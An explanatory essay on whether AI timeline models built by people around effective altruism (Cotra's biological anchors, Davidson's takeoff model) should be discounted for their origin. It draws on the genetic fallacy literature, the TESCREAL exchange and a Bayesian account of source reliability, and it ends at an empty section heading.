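# Does it matter who built an AI timeline model?

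## Which models are in dispute, and what is said against their origin?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Funders and researchers who want to prepare for it need some idea of when it will come, and a few of them have tried to calculate the date using timeline models. The maker of a timeline model states inputs, such as how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system and how fast that power is getting cheaper, and derives from them a probability for each year. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed these models in 2024, distinguished them from judgement-based forecasts, in which a person just gives an estimate. A model has steps that a stranger can follow, unlike a bare estimate, which has little behind it except the person who gave it.

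The best-known timeline models come from a small community of effective altruists and rationalists, many of whom expected transformative AI within decades before anyone had built a model of it. Some readers discount the models for that reason. Others answer that whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on who did it.

### Two models and the dates they gave

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety among other causes, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022) summarises her 169-page report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, based on comparisons with the human brain, a human childhood and the whole of evolution. She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger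 budgets would make that training feasible. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other accounts differ by a few years, such as Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), which gives roughly 50% by 2055. Cotra's own announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), said the numbers were still in flux and asked readers not to spread the key graphics, since the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Cotra moved her personal median to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) no longer treats a date in the 2050s as plausible.

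In January 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on Cotra's model to address a different main question, how long takeoff would last, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023). Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as the first. The model uses economic growth theory to calculate how quickly AI development would cross that gap, including the help that early AI systems would give to AI research. In the full report, which Open Philanthropy published, the median simulated takeoff lasts about three years; one run in ten takes less than ten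 months, and one in ten more than twelve years. The same simulations put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional) at 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's framework on the same assumptions about training requirements.

Davidson's work produces two main estimates, a date and a duration, and an objection to its origin may apply more to one than to the other.

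### Who paid, who wrote and who reviewed

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them rank the risks of advanced AI among the most pressing problems. The rationalist community overlaps with it and grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Cotra posted the draft report there for comment. Yudkowsky's organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

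One foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded both models. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work on AI safety to 2015 and puts its giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at more than $4 billion across all causes. Alexander guessed in 2022 that it had most of the money in AI safety, which is why an "informal" report for its internal use mattered to so many people outside it.

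Writers and reviewers knew one another too. Davidson credits many of the core ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy and MIRI, and thanks Cotra and Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, for feedback. Another reviewer wrote most of the passage that explains the framework in Davidson's post. The research group behind Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* coded the model and ran its simulations. Eli Lifland, also a reviewer, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. Alexander, the most widely read commentator on these models, co-wrote it too.

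Still, Davidson's acknowledgements also include the economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec, as well as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who were not sympathetic readers. Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, describes a long-running conflict between people around Open Philanthropy, who expected AI to arrive gradually and thought humanity might well survive it, and people around MIRI, who expected something sudden and catastrophic. Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method and expected AI sooner. Anyone who wants to correct a model for "the community's prior" therefore has to specify whose prior they mean and in which direction it shifted the model's results.

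### The case for judging only the model

A reader who suspects that Cotra wanted an early date can open the spreadsheet and check. Cotra published the model's code along with the report, and Davidson's model has a public website where anyone can change the inputs. In Cotra's spreadsheet, Alexander changed the weights on the biological comparisons and cut the maximum share of national output spent on training from 1% to 0.1%. He also assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in chip prices and faster improvement in algorithms. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. He thought this was a small change, but about 13 years is perhaps more significant than he allowed when the original wait was 32 years. The exercise showed him how much the date depends on the disputed choices, which he could not have learned from information about Cotra's friends.

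A critic who knows only that a forecaster had some motive also cannot tell whether to add years to the forecast or subtract them. In the 2026 retrospective, Alexander lists several suspicions about motive under "the bad critiques": that forecasters are building hype, that they want to frighten people, that they date AGI late enough that nobody can check, and that they date it early enough that they will live to benefit. The last two would shift a date in opposite directions.

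The useful criticism came from reading Cotra's report and did not depend on knowing who employed Cotra. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, pointed out that Cotra had based the forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers and had admitted to spending little time on it. According to Alexander, that input is what made the date wrong.

Karnofsky made a related complaint in the *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Much of Yudkowsky's critique, he wrote, amounts to judging the report by its reference class instead of by its assumptions. The full position, reconstructed here from Alexander and Karnofsky, is that dismissing a timeline model because of who made it commits the genetic fallacy, the error of treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true.

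### The case for looking at the makers

By Alexander's count, Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and somebody had to choose a range for each. Suppose a modeller's first run gives the year 2150. This looks absurd to the modeller, who rechecks the inputs, finds two that were too pessimistic, and gets 2045. That looks reasonable, so the modeller stops checking. Each revision may be defensible, but the inputs behind 2045 never got the scrutiny that the inputs behind 2150 did. An outsider sees the final values and the arguments for them, but not the discarded runs or the point at which the modeller felt satisfied. The modeller's prior beliefs are a clue to where that point was.

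Alexander suspects that people who build timeline models, including Davidson, adjust their parameters until the result matches the prevailing mood, without being consciously dishonest. In mid-2023, the mood was that human-level AI would arrive in the 2030s or early 2040s, and Davidson's model gave a date of 2043.

The makers of these models acknowledge that their forecasts involve judgement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how to adjust the published rates of algorithmic progress. Davidson reached a personal estimate by adjusting the simulation results by eye to allow for things the model leaves out. Their openness is to their credit, but a reader may still wonder what guided their judgement.

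The match with prevailing opinion does not prove much by itself, because a sound model would also match that opinion if it was sensible. Alexander concedes that Davidson may have built a great model. In the discussion under a 2025 post by Yudkowsky on Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, a contributor who did much of the engineering for Davidson's report recalls that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If so, Davidson did not fit the date to the excitement that followed ChatGPT, though he could still have fitted it to the opinion of 2021.

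Alexander is less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because he thinks there was no settled opinion about takeoff speeds for Davidson to match, and because the answer sounds a little crazy. The first reason is weaker than the second, since Davidson did have a prior to match, though a less public one. Alexander writes in the same essay that Open Philanthropy and MIRI had been arguing about takeoff for years, and that Davidson was fleshing out Open Philanthropy's side.

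A related criticism is about the kind of forecast, whoever makes it. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) cites Platt's Law, the quip that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the day of writing. Cotra's forecast of 2052, written in 2020, is uncomfortably close to that. The evidence for the quip is mixed. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past predictions, the fit was poor until he dropped every date after 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary. The median forecast was then 25 years away. Convergence Analysis also raises the problem of information cascades, in which forecasters borrow from one another, so ten similar dates may contain much less evidence than ten independent ones. This worry is fair in a small community that reviews its own reports.

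### Three claims inside one accusation

"It came out of effective altruism" can mean that the model is false, that it is weak evidence, or that it deserves closer checking. Much of the dispute arises because people shift between these meanings.

A reader might think transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2052, then learn that Cotra's model gives a 50% chance. If the model's origin shows that it is false, meaning that its dates are too early, the reader should end up below 20%. If the origin makes the model weak evidence, the reader should stay near 20%, perhaps a little above. If the origin is a reason for closer checking, the reader has to check the model before arriving at a new number.

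The charge of falsehood needs by far the most support. It is odd to call a timeline model false, because a 50% chance by 2052 is compatible with arrival in 2030 or in 2090. The critic has to mean that the probabilities are wrong, and that we can tell from who built the model which way to move them. No published author seems to argue this about Cotra's or Davidson's model by name. The accusations of hype and scaremongering that Alexander lists come closest, but he attributes them to nobody in particular. The charge as stated here is therefore a reconstruction, though it will be familiar to anyone who has followed arguments about AI online.

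Alexander argues in a 2023 essay that a model is weak evidence, for reasons that involve its makers. Karnofsky, whose foundation paid for Cotra's report, says something similar for reasons that don't involve them. His summary counts the many assumptions and uncertain estimates against the method's reliability, and notes that it lacks the decades of expert work behind climate models. Rejecting the model removes a reason to expect transformative AI around 2052, but it gives no reason to expect it later. Alexander accuses many of Cotra's critics of making this mistake when they go from "the model could be wrong" to "things will carry on as normal".

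The most modest objection is that a model's origin is a reason to check it more closely. This makes no claim about the date. A reader with limited time and five models to check might reasonably start with the one whose makers had a view beforehand, or the one with the most money at stake. As applied to these models by name, this objection is also a reconstruction. The makers can answer it if someone with no stake in the result inspects the inputs and finds that they hold up, whereas Cotra could do nothing to answer the charge that her model is false because of where she worked.

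Yudkowsky's complaint against Open Philanthropy mixes three objections and reverses the usual accusation. Yudkowsky (2025) argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the foundation's dates were too late, that it reached them by bad reasoning, and that those dates controlled who got funding. He recalls staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the view that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. A researcher who had worked at a lab funded by Open Philanthropy agrees in reply that a median of about thirty years fairly describes the organisation's view around 2020. The same researcher doubts that this made much difference to technical grants, and remembers a staff member refusing to state a view for fear that grantees would adopt it. Another participant recalls a private event in 2018 where people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously and insisted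 on secrecy, because they feared that openness would draw others into building AI.

Outsiders cannot check most of these recollections. If they are accurate, they bear on how much a reader could learn from Cotra's report about what the foundation's circle privately believed, and on how carefully grantees should have read it. They are not evidence that 2052 was too late, a claim Yudkowsky supports with his 2021 argument about brains and computers.

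## When is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin?

People who defend timeline models against remarks about effective altruism rely on the rule against the genetic fallacy. Genetic reasoning is any argument for or against a belief based on how the belief came about. It is not always fallacious, because some origins do bear on whether a claim is true, and the rule is of little use until we know which ones.

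### From Kekulé's dream to Bulverism

Maarten Boudry (2021), in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, credits the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says only that it probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. Writers first used it for the mistake of confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. In the terms Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1938, the mistake is to confuse the context of discovery (how a scientist came to think of a theory) with the context of justification (the reasons to accept it).

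The standard example is August Kekulé, the German chemist who said he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. If Kekulé had told a colleague only about the dream, the colleague would have had no good reason to believe in the ring. Chemists have since found so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters.

The term has spread well beyond science, and textbooks don't agree on what it covers. Klement found that some count any judgment of a belief by its causes, favourable or not, while others count only attempts to discredit it. One author defines the fallacy as discrediting a claim by its source, but then explains that origins are irrelevant to whether an idea is any good, which would rule out praise as well. Klement's own example covers both praise and discredit. A politician who backs gun control because of a study of her constituents may still be right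 about it, and one who backs it even though it loses her campaign money is brave but may still be wrong.

In his 1941 essay "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis described a narrower version of the mistake, in which you assume that your opponent is wrong and then explain how he came to be so silly. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that refutation is unnecessary. Lewis's remedy is to show that someone is wrong before explaining why he is wrong. If a man believes that he has a large balance at the bank, you can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by doing the sum, not by studying his character.

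This is good advice about sums, but it is less helpful for a calculation like Davidson's, which contains dozens of ranges that somebody had to choose and that cannot be confirmed by arithmetic.

### When an origin is evidence

Klement starts from the textbook view that a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from looking or from a blow to the head. But the origin is evidence of whether a belief is true when the way the belief was formed is connected with the facts, as looking is.

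The closest connection between a belief's origin and its truth is causal. If the cat's being on the mat helped cause the belief that it is there, the belief must be true. This argument is deductively valid, but Klement admits that it is close to circular, because nobody could establish the premise without already knowing where the cat is. An argument from reliability is more useful. Suppose someone with good eyesight formed the belief by looking at the mat from a few feet away in daylight. Beliefs formed that way are almost always true, so this one probably is too. We can accept that conclusion without seeing the cat, as long as we know how the person formed the belief.

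Klement adds a looser variant, in which the belief comes from some other fact that makes the claim likely. For example, a forecaster might come to expect AI soon by watching the price of computing fall. This case fits the variant only if falling prices do make it likely that AI will arrive soon.

Similar arguments can count against a belief. The fact that makes a belief false might also cause it, as when mirrors make a cat under the mat look like a cat on top of it. Or the process behind a belief might be anti-reliable, producing falsehoods more often than truths, in which case the belief is probably false. Klement thinks that people can rarely make either argument plausibly. His examples of anti-reliability are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions.

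Most bad ways of forming beliefs are just haphazard. Klement mentions wishful thinking and the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and so gets about half of them right. If a friend tells you it will rain tomorrow and you then learn that the prediction came from the toy, you should go back to whatever you thought about the weather before, not conclude that it will stay dry. Klement's asymmetry is that a good origin can support a belief, while a bad one usually just removes that support.

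Epistemologists now commonly use John Pollock's terms for the difference. Evidence undercuts a belief when it removes a reason for holding it, and rebuts the belief when it gives a reason to think it false. If a wall looks red to you and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking the wall is red, though it may still be red. If the decorator tells you that she painted it white, you have a reason to think it isn't red. An unreliable origin undercuts a belief, but an origin rebuts a belief only if it is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs more often than true ones.

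Klement applies this to people who reject a belief because of the class, sex or politics of whoever holds it. Doing so is sound only if that group's beliefs on the subject are very likely to be false. The same condition applies to rejecting an AI timeline model because effective altruists built it.

When a claim is as specific as a date, it can come from an anti-reliable process without that being evidence against it. Suppose an astrologer tells each client the day of the year on which they will meet their future spouse, and is right one time in 365. Nearly all beliefs formed this way are false, so the process is anti-reliable by Klement's definition. But the client should give the predicted day the same chance after the visit as before it, about one in 365. The prediction is almost certainly false, but only because any given day is unlikely. It would be evidence against that day only if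 the astrologer missed more often than a random guess does.

The same problem applies to the claim that this community's AI forecasts nearly always turn out wrong. If "wrong" means missing the exact year, the claim is true of every community. A rebuttal would need to show that this community's predicted dates are too early more often than too late.

### "Informed people believe it"

We seldom know how a belief arose, so we guess at the best explanation. Klement imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He knows he doesn't pick up such beliefs by consulting toys. The best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or something equally reliable, so it is probably true. He has reasoned from the mere existence of a belief to its truth. Klement thinks philosophers have neglected this pattern and that it is much more common than they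 suppose.

Genetic reasoning, which judges a claim by its origin, is common in conversations about AI. One argument is that the people who have thought longest about transformative AI expect it within decades, and the best explanation is that they have seen good evidence, so it probably will arrive within decades. This argument uses the origin of a belief to support it, which is not fallacious, and anyone who defers to a doctor reasons the same way.

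Someone who argues from the cause of a belief to its truth has made that cause a premise, and a critic may attack a premise. Klement calls this reply a genetic counterargument. Suppose a moral philosopher says that a theory must be true because its truth best explains why we have the intuitions we do. A critic can answer that her culture explains the intuitions better. That reply would be a textbook case of the genetic fallacy in another setting, but it is fair here because it shows that her argument is unsound. It doesn't show that the theory is false. Likewise, a critic can say that people around effective altruism expect AI soon because they read the same few authors at an impressionable age and made friends with others who had read them too. If that explains the belief better than evidence does, the argument from informed opinion fails.

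A critic who proposes another explanation has to give some reason for preferring it. For example, "they all read LessWrong" competes with "they noticed early what was happening to computers", and both could be partly true.

The counterargument also applies to only some arguments about timelines. Cotra's calculation derives a date from estimates of computation and cost, and it doesn't use the premise that sensible people believe the answer. A story about the sociology of LessWrong therefore doesn't address it. The same story would be a good reply to someone who says that AI must be close because so many clever people think so.

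The guest might then argue that the calculation must be sound because a careful person made it and found no mistakes. This too is an argument from origin. Klement describes a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem and reassures himself that he is good at spotting bad proofs. It would be fair to point out that he wrote this one under great stress or pressure to publish. That doesn't change whether the proof is valid, but it gives him less reason to trust his feeling that it works.

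### The genetic heuristic

In 2021 Karnofsky complained that Yudkowsky was judging Cotra's report by its reference class. Yudkowsky had already written about when it is acceptable to judge a belief by its origin, in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). He begins by asking what could determine how far we can rely on a belief, if not its causes. We trust a chess move from the computer Deep Blue because we understand how its program searches, even though we couldn't check the move ourselves.

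Yudkowsky distinguishes the original cause of a belief from its current standing, which is the sum of all the evidence now known for and against it. He concludes that genetic reasoning is a fallacy when the belief has justifications beyond its origin but the accuser presents the origin "as if it settled the issue". For the legitimate uses, he adopted the term "the genetic heuristic", which the computer scientist Hal Finney had suggested in a comment.

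The rule is sound but leaves a large gap, because almost every claim has some justification beyond its origin. The evidence for benzene's structure is so strong that the dream is irrelevant, while a rumour has next to no evidence behind it. The rule doesn't settle how to judge claims with a moderate amount of support, which might include any timeline model. Yudkowsky says that without clear-cut evidence we do need to pay attention to sources, trusting experts whose field has earned it and distrusting people with suspect motives "if they cannot present arguments independent of their own authority". Technical arguments take priority where they exist. Yudkowsky warns readers not to expect to learn much about a technical question from "sagely psychoanalyzing the personalities involved", and to be wary of attacks on the origins of beliefs they already dislike.

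One commenter under the essay thought that this gave too little credit to genetic reasoning. The commenter imagined a drug company scientist who works hard and honestly to show that a new drug doesn't cause side effect X, the most likely reason for it to fail. Nearly all the thinking has gone into X, and little into harms that wouldn't occur to people who wanted the drug to pass. The commenter concludes that no evidence from a biased source can be trusted, which goes too far, because the work on X may be excellent. But the example shows how motive can affect research without causing errors in it.

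The essay also advises people who have turned against a source to doubt everything they learned from it, and to be very suspicious if it all still seems right. But they aren't entitled to believe the opposite, since "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". Someone who lost faith in effective altruists after picking up short timelines from them has a reason to work the question out afresh.

Boudry is more willing than Yudkowsky to use origins against beliefs, but he begins with a case where this plainly fails. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry brought this up when Western countries considered their own bans. The argument was worthless because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Similarly, the proof that there is no largest prime number is just as good if you learned it from a Nazi, while drunk and with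 money riding on the answer.

Most beliefs have no proof behind them, and Boudry argues that explaining how such a belief arose can seriously weaken the case for it. People at séances believe in ghosts because the cup on the Ouija board spells out messages while nobody seems to steer it. Psychologists have found that people make tiny, unnoticed muscle movements that are enough to move the cup. Boudry thinks it absurd to say that this finding leaves the belief in ghosts as likely to be true as before. He uses the philosopher Guy Kahane's term "off-track process" for any cause of a belief, such as repressed guilt, that is unrelated to whether the belief is true.

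This doesn't really contradict Klement's claim that a bad origin leaves the truth of a belief open. The muscle movements remove the participants' reason for believing in ghosts, and a belief that loses its only support becomes as plausible as it was without that support. Ghosts were already very implausible, so the discovery feels like a refutation. A claim that was plausible beforehand would still be plausible after the same kind of discovery. Boudry agrees that such arguments are never deductively valid, and that calling them valid would be a fallacy. His title suggests a stronger claim, but he mostly objects to people who dismiss an argument as soon as it mentions a belief's origin.

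When a belief turns out to have a poor origin, how much confidence in it should drop depends on how plausible the claim was otherwise. Two people can agree about everything in the history of effective altruism and still disagree about AI in 2050, because they started with different beliefs about AI.

### The TESCREAL exchange

The most prominent argument from the origins of beliefs about AI is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism (the wish to enhance humans through technology), Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what we do now). Torres used to be a longtermist. The paper's list of wealthy backers includes Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the foundation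 that paid for Cotra's and Davidson's models, so their circle belongs to the bundle however one reads the paper.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other ideologies are closely connected to it, so all of them trace back to eugenics. They argue that the communities also overlap today. They quote offensive statements by leading figures, and point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, whom they regard as a scientific racist. In their view, these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, though not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to them. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, links past and present most directly in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which states that the framework behind the pursuit of AGI is rooted in eugenics and that "as a result" many of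 the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument in the paper that doesn't rely on history. They argue that a system meant to do anything at all has no defined purpose, so engineers can't design proper tests for it, and that it is therefore unsafe.

The accusation of a genetic fallacy appeared before the paper did, in *Against TESCREALISM* (2023), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog that answers a Twitter thread by Torres and a magazine article by Dave Troy. The blogger objects that Torres passes guilt for eugenics from one movement to the next, so that if a eugenicist began one movement and it mingled with a second, the second is guilty too. By that standard, anyone with a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. The blogger says that the philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, and asks whether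 we should therefore discount everything that descends from Rawls. The blogger also objects to bundling the movements at all, because anyone can discredit a view by grouping it with worse ones, as when someone lumps democracy together with fascism and communism as varieties of "rule of the people".

These objections work against one inference, that a present belief is false or wicked because of its ancestry alone. A critic who inferred "AGI is not coming" from "eugenicists developed transhumanism" would have to show that ideas with this ancestry tend to be false, and nobody in the exchange tries to. Gebru and Torres don't draw that conclusion about AGI from the genealogy. Their historical claims are mostly about motives and attitudes, to which history is relevant. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres presents the genealogy as an explanation of what motivates the companies. An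 account of a project's origins may be bad history, but it isn't an instance of the genetic fallacy merely because it is about origins.

DAIR's "as a result" is the weak point, because attitudes can die out over a century and a movement can acquire racists who owe nothing to its founders. Descent therefore can't establish what effective altruists think today. The offensive statements are better evidence, and they would be just as good whatever transhumanism's origins, but they come without a comparison to other groups. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Torres says of discriminatory ideas around the bundle that "once you start looking for them, they show up everywhere". A search like that turns up examples in any large group, and it doesn't show whether they are more frequent here than among, say, economists or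 surgeons. The blogger replies that a few bad members don't discredit a movement, which is right but doesn't address how frequent the examples are.

Accusing the paper of a genetic fallacy is no reason to reject all of it, because the accusation doesn't affect its argument about undefined systems. Whether engineers can test a general-purpose system well enough by testing many of its uses doesn't depend on Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics.

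In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan concedes more to the critics and doesn't accuse them of the fallacy. Brennan thinks the label is useful to outsiders because it identifies assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both believe that the future will get very strange very quickly and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would similarly be struck mainly by how much they agree on. These shared assumptions are the part of the genealogy that matters for timelines, because they bear on how independent the forecasts are, even when the forecasters disagree about everything else.

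Brennan objects that Torres treats these people as if they all held one creed, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts, and that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone in thirty years. Brennan mentions in passing that models built by people worried about AI generally put the date long before 2100, as evidence that their worry is sincere and doesn't rest on some absurdly small probability. This would be poor evidence that the date is right, because the worried people built the models.

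The defenders don't always keep to their own standard. *Against TESCREALISM* ends by calling the people who use the label "fundamentally unserious people guided by ideology". Brennan, after many pages of argument on the merits, says Torres can dismiss the whole movement because Torres opposes economic growth. Both remarks explain a critic's view by the critic's outlook, as Bulver did. Neither remark affects whether Torres is right about eugenics or testing.

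### What follows from "its authors expected short timelines"

Critics often offer this sentence as a complete argument against a model, but it leaves out how the authors came to hold the belief it names. Klement's arguments all require some account of that, so no one can draw a conclusion from the sentence alone.

If a model's authors expected AI soon because they had followed the cost of computing for years, their expectation was based on relevant facts and counts slightly in the model's favour. If they expected it because they loved science fiction, their expectation came from a process that doesn't track the truth, and it is not evidence. *Against TESCREALISM* and the article it attacks disagree about where fears about AI come from. Troy, who wrote the article, says they originate in science fiction, while Brennan says they come from "lots of smart people thinking about the trajectory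 of AI". Neither offers much evidence. Brennan partly concedes the point by wishing that more of the people who discuss the future had not "obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16". Most real histories are probably mixed, as when a teenager reads the novels and then spends ten years reading about chips.

Even with the history unknown, some conclusions are available and some are not.

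| "Its authors expected short timelines, so ..." | Does it follow? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| the model's dates are too early | No | This is a rebuttal, and needs evidence that such authors err early more often than late |
| the model contains a mistake | No | A mistake has to be in an input or a step, where a reader can look for it |
| people who expect long timelines are right | No | Their forecast needs reasons of its own |
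| the authors' confidence in the result adds little to the result | Yes | They were already confident before they built the model |
| "all the informed people agree" is a weaker argument than it seems | Yes, if a shared source explains the agreement better than shared evidence does | This is Klement's genetic counterargument |
| inputs that rest only on the authors' judgement need support from elsewhere | Yes | For these inputs, the authors' reliability is the whole of the justification |

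The same test applies to favourable stories about a claim's origin. A model's author may have expected a later date and reported the earlier one reluctantly, but that doesn't make the model right, just as losing money over her stand doesn't make the politician right about gun control.

Most of the real dispute over Cotra's and Davidson's models concerns inputs that rest on judgement, such as how far to adjust the published rate of algorithmic progress. If an enthusiast supplied the price of computer chips, a reader can look up the price. But a reader can't look up the right adjustment, so if an enthusiast chose it, the reader has to decide how much to trust the enthusiast.

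## How much should a source's leanings change our confidence?

Sources rarely deserve complete trust or none at all, and probability theory offers a way to trust them by degrees. Hahn, Harris and Corner worked out this method for everyday arguments in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), and it applies to forecasts of transformative AI with little change.

### Bayes' rule with a doubtful source

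Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. You start with a prior, the probability you gave a claim before seeing the evidence. You then adjust it using the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way and should not change your confidence. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence should raise it.

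When the evidence is somebody's report, you also don't know whether that person is reliable. Hahn and colleagues deal with this by averaging over the two possibilities:

P(report | claim) = P(report | claim, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The left-hand side is the probability that the person makes the report given that the claim is true (the bar means "given"). The same sum with the claim false gives the other probability in the likelihood ratio. The formula assumes that a person's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. That seems reasonable here, since the arrival date of AI has no effect on how careful Cotra was in 2020.

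In this formula, trust in the source multiplies the strength of the evidence. Someone who says "soon" out of habit is as likely to say it when it is false as when it is true, so the term for unreliability adds the same amount to the ratio's numerator and denominator and moves the ratio towards 1. Stronger evidence therefore changes our confidence a lot when we trust the source and very little when we don't. Some psychologists of persuasion had suggested that trust and strength of evidence are added instead, in which case trust in the source would add as much to a weak argument as to a strong one.

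### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years. A modeller then publishes a forecast, which for simplicity is either "soon" (within 20 years) or "late". A reliable modeller forecasts "soon" 80% of the time when that is correct and 20% of the time when it is not. An unreliable modeller, whose leanings drive the result, forecasts "soon" 90% of the time in both cases. The reader thinks there is a 60% chance that this modeller is reliable.

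The modeller forecasts "soon". If AI is coming soon, the probability of that forecast was 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.84. If it isn't, the probability was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.48. The likelihood ratio is 0.84 / 0.48 = 1.75. A prior of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 1.75 gives odds of 5.25 to 7, or 43%.

If the reader had been sure the modeller was reliable, the ratio would have been 4 and their confidence would have risen to 63%. The reader's doubts removed about 20 of the 33 points the forecast would otherwise have added. Their confidence still ends up above 30%, because the forecast could lower it only if the source were more likely to make that forecast when it was false than when it was true.

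A partly reliable source can also move belief only so far, however good the evidence. Suppose that the modeller, if reliable, never makes a mistake. The two probabilities become 0.96 and 0.36, and the reader's belief reaches 53%. Improving the method cannot raise it further, because the reader cannot distinguish a perfect model's "soon" from that of someone who would have said it anyway. Hahn and colleagues plot a similar case, with a prior of 50% and a 60% chance of reliability. They raise the likelihood ratio of the message from 2.25 to nearly ten trillion, and belief still levels out short of certainty.

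A timeline modeller who faces a suspicious audience therefore gains little from making the model more sophisticated, but may gain a good deal from giving that audience reasons for trust.

### How people weigh sources in experiments

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. Ninety-seven sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another of a claim, such as that a new drug is safe. The speaker cited either one or fifty experiments that had found no side effects, and had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should be. They gave higher ratings when the source was better and when there was more evidence. The two also interacted, with especially high ratings for fifty experiments in *Science*.

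In the other experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates reported their own beliefs. They read an advertising line for an energy drink and said how strongly they believed the drink would give them more energy. Then they read a message recommending the drink, either from a spam email or from an independent consumer watchdog, and answered again. The strongest message gave test statistics, a weaker one quoted athletes, and the weakest described the drink's colour and bubbles.

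Source and message interacted again, but the pattern was less clear. The watchdog changed minds significantly more than the spam email when the message quoted athletes, but not when it used the statistics or the bubbles. Hahn and colleagues point out that this is compatible with Bayes' rule, under which a better source can have a larger or smaller effect depending on how convincing the argument is overall. They are right, but a theory that permits both patterns is hard to contradict with twenty students in each group.

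Even the watchdog's statistics brought average belief to only 7.6 out of 10. This could be the levelling out that the formula implies, or people's usual reluctance to use the ends of a scale. Neither experiment shows that the students gave the sources the right weight, because the reliability of an imaginary email is unknown.

### Forecasts against the source's leaning

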